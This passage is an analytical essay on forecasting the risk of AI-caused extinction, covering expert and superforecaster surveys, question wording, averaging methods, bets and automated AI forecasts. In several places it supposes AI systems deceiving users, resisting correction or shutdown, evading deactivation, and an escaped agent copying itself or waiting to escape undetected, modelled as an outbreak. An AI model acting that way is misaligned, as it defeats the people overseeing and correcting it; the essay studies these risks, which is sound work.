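where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). D is zero when a and b are equal and grows as they move apart. The value would be greatest if the answer told Alice for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Her question about shutdown has 2.08% of that maximum value, so it would remove about a fiftieth of her uncertainty. That was a good score by the study's standards.

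The table below gives each group's median answers for some of the strongest cruxes. The researchers took each median separately, so the figures in a row don't have to average out as Alice's do.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does / doesn't | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
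| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

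The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question about alignment researchers had 2.43% of the maximum value for the median concerned participant and none for the median sceptic. The question about superforecasters had 1.15% for the median sceptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant. This may be reasonable rather than tribal, since a person might expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only if they had seen something important. But it doesn't identify what they would have seen, and an outsider who trusts neither group learns little from it.

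Of all the questions in the study, the one about replication and deactivation was expected to bring the groups closest together. It names METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator. The researchers took a typical pair, one person from each group, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. On average, learning the answer would reduce that gap by 5.35%, to 21.48 points.

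That sounds worse than it is, because a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect to move far. A 10% chance of rising to 1% would account for the entire original estimate. If evaluators did reach this conclusion, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. The sceptics would regard that as a large change of mind, but it would narrow the gap by less than one percentage point.

Other events would move the sceptics little. They would put the risk at only 1.3% even if AI had killed large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. Such events would raise the concerned group's median to 37% in ten-minute forecasts, but lower it to 17% on a similar question that the group considered for about an hour. A median of eleven people's forecasts is unstable, so the difference may be noise. With more time, people may also have thought about how governments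 would respond to the deaths.

Most of these questions aren't due to resolve until 2030. The question about evaluators could resolve yes sooner, but a yes may be hard to recognise. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, though alarming, isn't a finding that AI agents can acquire resources and survive attempts to shut them down. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post also found the criteria unclear. Evading deactivation might only require an AI to start new copies when someone switches one off, or it might require breaking into secure computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers.

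### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare the groups' accuracy. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

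Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and to AI systems reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
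| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal had been 2035, and the experts' 2030.

If these four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. They weren't independent, since one unexpectedly good generation of models could produce all four, so the true figure is much lower, though the experts still clearly did better on AI.

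The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. So the AI experts may have understood something the superforecasters missed, or specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own technology.

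The overall scores are a poor test of either explanation because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change does well on such questions, and individual forecasters failed to beat either that rule or one that extended the current trend.

The institute also checked whether the people with the best short-run scores gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

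This may reflect the questions more than the forecasters. The tournament's organisers had found that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Their agreement is an example of evidential screening in real data, at least over the first two or three years, because no result in 2024 could show which group was right about 2100.

### What the surprise about AI implies

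High estimators can fairly say that the superforecasters, whose low figures sceptics like to quote, misjudged how fast AI would improve. Sceptics gave low figures partly because they expected slow progress. One sceptic said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If AI is arriving a few decades earlier than he expected, he should now be more worried about 2100.

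In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied had put the probability of extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.225%. On this assumption their median rose more than fourfold to 1%, which was still half of the 2% that the experts gave without the assumption. The follow-up question didn't specify that AI had to be the cause of extinction, so the true increase may be smaller. For extinction by 2200, given the same assumption, the median was 3% among superforecasters and 7% among experts.

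People who give low estimates can therefore reply that fast progress doesn't imply extinction. The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. They gave low estimates mainly because they thought that killing everyone would be very difficult and that people would respond to warnings, and a gold medal in mathematics has little bearing on either belief.

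Both groups had also said in advance that such achievements would change their risk estimates only slightly. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12%, compared with 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group would lower its estimate from 23.75% to 20%. The sceptics did not always expect less of AI than the concerned group did. They gave it a 20% chance of solving such problems, while the concerned group gave it 10%.

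This reply is a strong answer to the claim that the Olympiad result refutes low estimates, but it is a weaker defence of a superforecaster who has underestimated AI on all four tests. A person's statement that further progress wouldn't worry them much is also a judgement about AI, and the same lack of understanding could have affected it. The sceptics' confidence that people will notice danger in time depends partly on how suddenly new abilities appear, and they have a poor record of predicting that.

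A third reading is that neither side's record carries over to forecasts about extinction. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions lasting up to two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite work by Tetlock and others in which experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of question but were much less accurate than their two-year forecasts. Nobody has tested 75-year forecasts. The AI experts have no long record, and four AI results are too few to provide one.

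Even so, some people treat the superforecasters' resistance as evidence. A commenter on the institute's summary of the 2023 study argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought that failing to persuade clever people with a good predictive record was an extremely strong sign that such an argument isn't good enough. Another commenter had pointed out that predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same. That explains why the concerned group's arguments are long, but it doesn't make the group's conclusion more likely.

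The commenter's inference is weaker because good forecasters do not all give low estimates. A reader of the tournament's announcement noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus, two of the strongest performers in Alexander's forecasting contests, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample and that members of the same community influence one another. Still, someone who wants to defer to the best forecasters has to choose which ones, and the estimate depends on that choice.

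More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, and a no the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. As with the Olympiad, though, this tests who understands the pace of AI.

The question about replication and evading shutdown bears more directly on the danger. The concerned group's median probability for a yes was 25 times the sceptics', so a yes would be a serious forecasting failure for the sceptics on a subject they consider relevant. A no would favour the sceptics by about 1.3 to 1. But by the participants' own account, even a yes would raise the sceptics' median estimate only to 1%, while the concerned group's would then be 25%.

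## How far the answer depends on how the question is asked

Comparing the two sides' estimates makes sense only if people hold a fairly stable belief about the risk and report it when asked. An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that many members of the public don't.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates to compare their answers with those of its tournament participants. When it asked for percentages, the graduates' medians were close to the experts'. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". titotal quotes the results.

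| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

titotal describes a fall from 5% to 1 in 30 million, but that compares extinction from any cause with extinction by AI.

The median percentage put the probability of human extinction at 15,000 times that of the lightning death in the example, while the median "1 in X" answer put it at one-fiftieth. Even if some people skipped the follow-up, that couldn't plausibly explain a 750,000-fold difference. By comparison, the estimates of 0.12% and 20% from the two sides in the 2023 study differ by a factor of about 170.

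titotal thinks the best explanation is anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to move towards the first number a person hears, even an irrelevant one. In one experiment, people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after a roulette wheel had landed on a high number. The phrase "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind, and the lightning example strengthens the effect. But titotal points out that percentages could be an anchor too. Most percentages in everyday life lie between 1 and 100, and hardly anyone writes 0.00001%. He concludes that at least one set of answers, and possibly both, must be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

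People also have little to stop them from making such large errors. titotal contrasts this with estimating the population of Tanzania. Someone who doesn't know the figure can still be sure that it is above ten thousand and not much above a billion, a range of about five orders of magnitude. The probability of extinction has no similar lower limit.

The experiment changed two things at once, the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which mattered more. "1 in X" may also confuse people because a larger X means a smaller risk. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" might type a one and however many zeros seem right, without considering how a million differs from a hundred million.

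The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed with the answer format. It was 40% when people gave percentages and 50% when they gave "1 in X". This comparison is rough, but it suggests that people had a steadier view of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large any danger is. A survey might therefore be a reasonable way to learn how people rank risks, even if it is a poor way to learn how likely they think each one is.

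### Three wordings for AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has tested smaller changes in wording on these experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals. Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, all asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) adds the exact share of respondents who gave 10% or more under each wording.

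| Cause or period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to this outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely through loss of control than through AI advances in general. Yet people asked about loss of control gave higher answers. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error and is unlikely to be chance. The 2022 survey also produced medians of 5% for the general wording and 10% for the loss-of-control wording. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

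The doubling of the median makes the effect look larger than it was. Under the general wording, the median was 5% and 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, so at most about 3% gave an answer in between. If just four in every hundred respondents had moved from 5% to 10%, more than half would have given 10% or more, and the median would have doubled.

Every respondent also answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Assuming it would exist, they divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median for that outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. If anything, the mean should have been higher than for the other questions, since respondents no longer had to allow for the chance that nobody builds such machines. Having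 to divide the total among five outcomes may have discouraged very high answers.

Grace and colleagues call the answers to the three extinction questions "mostly consistent", which is fair compared with a ratio of 750,000. But all three questions asked for percentages. If that format raises everyone's answers, it would have raised them under every wording, and the medians would still agree.

The same AI researchers were much less consistent about dates. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance for the full automation of every occupation at 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. The 50% date for tasks also depended on the form of the answer. It was 17 years away when researchers named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and 34 years away when they gave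 probabilities for fixed years.

These answers are now three years old and date from the year GPT-4 came out. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and Hanania gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from a survey of researchers dated December 2024, probably the same one. The 10% median is evidence that researchers had become more worried only if they were asked about AI advances in general, for which the 2023 median was 5%. The 2023 median for loss of control was already 10%. The spread of the answers doesn't show which question they were asked, because the middle half covered 24 percentage points, midway between the 2023 figures of 19 for the general wording and 29 for loss of control.

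### Who answers

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. In 2023 AI Impacts reached about 18,500 researchers by email, and 15% took part. Of those who saw the general wording of the question, 47% put the risk at 10% or more. Among all the researchers invited, the share could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the non-respondents would have given an estimate that high, to 92%, if all of them would have.

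Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to think the bias was small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers offered $50 for taking part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10% had a particular interest in the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Some of the bias probably lowered the result, because researchers with first degrees from Asia replied less often and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment.

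Respondents who had thought about those social impacts only a little or very little still gave a median of 5%. They were unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about extinction, so their answers are the strongest evidence against the idea that committed worriers produced the survey's result.

But this group includes people who couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject, and its median was 5%, the same as for the researchers as a whole. College graduates also gave 5%, for extinction from any cause. Perhaps 5% is just what people tend to say when they mean "unlikely, but not impossible". titotal describes how a figure like this could also become common if a prominent thinker gives 5% in a report, others defer to it, and it eventually seems like the moderate position.

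Much larger differences appear when people choose to attend an event about the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports the audience's answers to a question adapted from AI Impacts' general wording. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to the self-selected audience. But the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and asked people to choose from ranges, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

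### Which average to report

The researchers' mean of 16.2% was more than three times their median of 5%. Answers can't go below zero, but some are far above 5%, and these pull the mean up. One person who says 90% adds as much to the total as 18 people who say 5%. The median depends only on the middle of the ranked answers, so it would be the same if that person had said 20%. A newspaper could truthfully report either figure as the "average" researcher's estimate.

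The choice of average matters even more when answers differ by orders of magnitude. titotal presents a survey of AI experts whose estimates of the chance of extinction within about five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean of those two extremes is 1 in 20, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1 in a million.

Forecasters who want to give very small answers more influence often use the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root, where n is the number of people, and convert the result back to a probability. Suppose five people put the risk at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The table shows the three averages and how they change if one person gives a different answer.

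| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 12.2% | 1% | 0.41% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 0.63% |
| Lowest falls from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 12.2% | 1% | 0.10% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, and here the geometric mean is most sensitive to how many zeros the least worried person writes. The right average depends on why the five disagree. If one of them has the right answer and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is correct. If all five are interpreting the same evidence and each makes a random error that multiplies or divides the odds, the geometric mean of odds makes better use of what they know. The median is safer if some of the extreme answers may be careless.

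The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether people update their estimates on new evidence before or after combining them. Suppose all five people see evidence that is ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Either order gives 3.9%. With the arithmetic mean, updating the average gives 58%, while averaging the updated estimates gives 31%.

A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. Grace suspects that many of the researchers who entered 0% or 1% when asked for percentages would have been better represented by tiny fractions of a percent. She notes that correcting those answers would not change the median and would hardly change the mean. But it could change the geometric mean enormously, so the format of the question and the choice of average can't be judged separately.

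### Do experts show the same effect?

One conclusion from the experiment with college graduates is that people have no probability of extinction in mind until someone asks for one, so the format of a survey produces their answers. The other is that the public handles small probabilities badly, and that people who work with probabilities would do better.

Grace argues that AI researchers probably don't mean something tiny when they say 5%. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave answers of 10% or more, and it would be strange if those were all failed attempts to express tiny probabilities. This is a good reply to the idea that people round their answers up. It is less effective against anchoring, because someone with no prior estimate isn't rounding and might sincerely choose 5% on one form and 1 in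 a million on another.

AI Impacts also points out that people who have thought a lot about the subject should have come across other examples of unlikely events. If such examples permanently lowered estimates, these people would give lower figures than everyone else, but their figures are similar or somewhat higher. This is some evidence against a lasting effect. But as in Field's survey, people who were already worried may have been more likely to think about the subject, which could hide a drop caused by the examples.

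Grace knows of only one observation of the effect, which was among college graduates. Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might apply to AI researchers, though they think training in quantitative subjects may reduce it. Superforecasters seem willing to give probabilities well below 1%, since their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, but their answer for 2100 might still change if the question were asked in a different format.

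Researchers could test this by dividing superforecasters and AI experts into four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in the form "1 in X", and one group of each kind would first see examples of unlikely events. The researchers could then show everyone the four medians and ask whether they wanted to change their answer. If the medians differed at first but then converged, the forecasters would have a belief that a careful survey could measure. If the medians still differed by a factor of thousands, anyone publishing a p(doom) would need to state the format of the question along with the number.

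## Questions that can be scored in place of extinction

Forecasters get no score to learn from on a question about extinction, however well it is worded. Bettors and researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward good answers before the outcome is known, or for other questions whose answers people will live to see.

### Bets on the end of the world

An ordinary bet can't show what people believe about extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract that pays £1 if AI kills everyone by 2050. The contract pays only if its holder is dead, so a trader who thinks extinction is 90% likely has no more reason to buy it than one who thinks it is impossible. The price should therefore fall to about zero whatever traders believe.

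The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes a partial remedy in which "the optimist prepays the pessimist." The pessimist can spend the money in the meantime, and repays a larger sum if the world doesn't end.

Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017 and published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world hasn't ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would lose even if an AI ruled over the survivors. The bet therefore doesn't cover every existential catastrophe. Greg Colburn later accepted the same terms, taking $250 from Caplan and agreeing to pay him $500 if he loses.

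If we ignore interest, the bet makes sense for anyone in Yudkowsky's position who thinks AI has more than a 50% chance of ending the world by 2030, and for Caplan if he thinks the chance is lower. But interest matters a lot here, because doubling the money over 13 years is equivalent to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation.

Suppose both men could borrow or save at 3% above inflation, so that $100 would grow to about $147 in 2017 money by 2030. If Caplan was going to save his $100 anyway, the bet gives him $200 instead of $147 if humanity survives, and he has no use for either sum if it doesn't, so he should take the bet even if he thinks doom is likely. Yudkowsky should refuse it however worried he is, because he could borrow $100 from a bank and owe only $147, which the bank also couldn't collect if humanity went extinct. His acceptance is evidence of his beliefs about AI only if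 he couldn't borrow at that rate, and even then he may have had other reasons to accept, such as wanting a public record of the disagreement.

Prepaid bets are also poor at distinguishing between the estimates most in dispute. Ignoring interest again, someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept $100 now and promise to repay up to $111 if humanity survives. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should promise up to $100.10. A small change in interest rates, or a small chance that the borrower won't pay, would outweigh that difference. The optimist could ask for collateral, but then the pessimist would have to set aside money the bet was supposed to let them spend.

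### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. The organisers can calculate the scores as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question is about 2100.

For the long-range questions in the 2022 tournament, according to Hadshar, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Suppose Priya puts the risk of extinction at 10% but expects the median superforecaster to say 0.5%. If that median turns out to be 0.38%, she gets a good score for her prediction, and her own 10% doesn't affect her score. The reward therefore affects her own estimate only indirectly. The hope is that she will study the question carefully to predict what other careful people will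 conclude, and improve her own answer as a result.

Karger and his colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, among other things. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that the method produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring. But Covid-19 forecasters had death counts and past epidemics to study. The result suggests that reciprocal scoring can get people to use the evidence they have, but this helps less when there is little evidence.

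Narayanan and Kapoor identify two assumptions behind the method. Forecasters who put in more effort must get closer to the truth, and they must have no better way to predict other people's answers than to work out the truth themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption for AI because they don't expect the available evidence to change anyone's mind.

The second assumption became harder to defend once the tournament published its medians. If participants in a new tournament expect everyone else to start from 0.38%, the safest strategy is to start there too. They would all score well, just as they would have if the published median had been 0.01% or 10%. Their answers would also be closer together than before, which a reader could mistake for progress. Organisers could recruit people who haven't seen the old medians, but anyone who knows the subject well has probably seen them.

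People who scored well in 2022 tended to be less worried than others in their group.

| Median chance of extinction by AI by 2100 | Whole group | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

This is weak evidence that the best forecasters give the lowest estimates, because the top fifths contained only 16 superforecasters and five experts. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that they may simply know one another's views, since they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. An expert who already agrees with the superforecasters would also find it easier to predict their answers.

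Questions about other people's opinions can confuse readers. The Forecasting Research Institute revised a report on its expert panel after critics found an error that came from asking panelists to predict other panelists' answers. A forecaster who expects 30% of a panel to say that AI progress has been rapid doesn't necessarily see a 30% chance of rapid progress. They may be sure that progress will be moderate and that 30% of the panel will misjudge it.

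### Forecasting smaller harms

Organisers can change the event being forecast instead of the reward. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. LEAP regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

Experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

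Unlike extinction, an event of this size would leave plenty of people to score the forecasts. But by the experts' figures, it would be only weak evidence about a much larger disaster. They gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Any such catastrophe would also count as one of the smaller events, so knowing that the smaller event will happen raises the chance of the catastrophe only to 2/62, or about 3.2%. This calculation is rough, because it combines group medians and leaves out what people might learn from the details of the event.

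Precise questions can also exclude events that people care about. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who had predicted that governments would soon intervene might feel vindicated by the suspension but would get no credit for it.

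Some of the panel's forecasts will be easy to score soon. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Many respondents expected AI to increase the losses mainly by making fraud more convincing. An accurate forecast would therefore show that someone understands fraud, but not necessarily that they understand whether people could lose control of AI.

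### Asking AI models for the forecasts

Tetlock's new project is the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO (Harford called it the Automatic AI Risks Outlook). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), it reports the median forecast of the top models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The forecasts run weekly, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), and each model searches the web before submitting probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

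The table compares AIRO's forecasts from 10 September 2026 for the largest harm it covers with those of LEAP's experts. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
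| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Harford's "less than 0.5 per cent" by 2030 matches AIRO's launch figure, but his "less than 5 per cent" by 2050 is lower than the models' median at launch, which was 6%. Individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AIRO runs weekly, so the median may have fallen before his column appeared on 23 September.

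AI models can answer hundreds of questions without tiring, so AIRO can show how their forecasts change from week to week and from one level of harm to the next. It also measures how the forecast risk depends on AI progress. When each model assumed that AI capabilities would reach the upper end of its own forecast for March 2027, the probability it gave for a catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high.

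The Forecasting Research Institute thinks these forecasts deserve attention partly because an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. Good Judgment, a commercial forecasting firm with an obvious interest in the answer, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says the benchmark compared AI with a frozen set of human forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers, and research has found that teams consistently beat individuals.

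Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but doubts that this skill extends to every kind of question. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional forecasts, which AIRO relies on to connect progress with risk. The institute is now testing whether models can predict the effects of a decision in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see its effects, which they cannot do with the development of AI.

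Forecasters who match superforecasters may still be poor at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. They and the top human forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, in 2026.

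AIRO's design also calls for caution because all four models at launch came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they may share errors that a median can't remove. The models also search the web and can find other people's published estimates of AI risk. If they rely on these, agreement between AIRO and the experts is weaker evidence than it seems, for much the same reason that copied medians are a problem in reciprocal scoring.

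AIRO's smaller harms can reach a given level of severity through deaths, illness or economic damage. The institute treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in economic damage, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count as an event on that scale. A forecaster could predict many such attacks correctly without knowing anything about what would make AI lethal.

### Measuring the causes instead

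The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* proposes that researchers stop estimating p(doom), the ultimate quantity, and instead estimate what it calls proximate quantities. For Covid-19, the ultimate quantity was the share of infected people who died, and the proximate quantities included how many infected people went to hospital and how severe their cases were. For AI, the proximate quantities include how often safety techniques fail and the conditions under which models deceive people.

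The Covid-19 estimates were useful because epidemiologists could calculate one from others. If 4% of infected people go to hospital, a quarter of those die, and hardly anyone dies elsewhere, then the disease kills about 1% of the people it infects. An epidemiologist who had estimated 10% would soon have seen from the hospital data that this was too high.

With AI, researchers can measure only the early steps. Suppose a model deceives its users in 2% of tests. To turn that into a probability of extinction, researchers would also need to know how often such deception would go undetected outside a laboratory, how often an undetected system would gain lasting control, and how often that would kill everyone. The Cosmos Institute acknowledges that no model connects what researchers can measure to the final outcome.

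The institute therefore offers proximate quantities as a way for researchers to make testable claims, not as a better way to calculate p(doom). One such claim is that models above a certain level of capability will resist correction. Governments could then set limits on observable harms, fund several approaches at once, and start with cheap, reversible measures. The institute points out that governments already prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one.

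This is good advice for research, but it leaves some decisions unresolved. The Cosmos Institute accepts that individual findings about deception don't show how much to spend on AI safety compared with pandemics. A government that bans any model that resists shutdown in 1% of tests has judged how dangerous such a model is, even if it never states a probability. Better measurements may not narrow the disagreement much either. In the adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that even one of the best short-run questions would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

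### When small failures predict large ones

Tests of present models and forecasts of smaller harms are evidence about extinction only if what holds on a small scale also holds on a large one. Reciprocal scoring depends on the same assumption, because its successes so far have been on questions about much smaller events.

Inference from small events to large ones works best when the same causes produce both, as with asteroids. This may be true of some AI disasters. If an attack on a whole country's power grid differs from an attack on one power company mainly in the number of targets, the frequency of small attacks is evidence about large ones, and so is a forecaster's record of predicting the small ones. Even then, the estimate becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond the data, as the extrapolation from terrorist attacks showed.

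The inference can fail completely if there is a threshold beyond which people can no longer correct a problem. A simple model of such a threshold uses the same mathematics as the spread of a disease. Suppose an AI agent escapes and copies itself while people try to shut the copies down. Let k be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone stops it. If k is below 1, every outbreak eventually dies out, and the average number of copies in total, including the first, is 1/(1 − k).

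| Average new copies per copy (k) | Average size of an outbreak | Chance that it never dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.1 | No limit | About 18% |

(The 18% assumes that the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for random counts of this kind.)

Someone who had studied a thousand outbreaks with k at 0.5 could predict the size of the next one well. They would never have seen an outbreak that people failed to stop, so they might conclude that one was very unlikely. They would be right until k passed 1. After that, their good record on small outbreaks would not show how well they could predict the largest ones.

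Small outbreaks could still give a warning if k rose gradually. Their average size would grow from two copies to five and then ten as k approached 1. But if a single new model raised k from 0.5 to 1.1, there would be no intermediate outbreaks. There might also be no warning if AI agents could tell that an escape would fail and waited until it would succeed. A long period without incidents could then mean either that AI was safe or that it was waiting.

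Crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily lead to extinction. Some computer worms have spread faster than people could remove them, but people eventually improved their defences. To estimate p(doom), a forecaster would still have to judge whether people could do the same against an AI that was trying to stop them, and what the AI would do if they couldn't.

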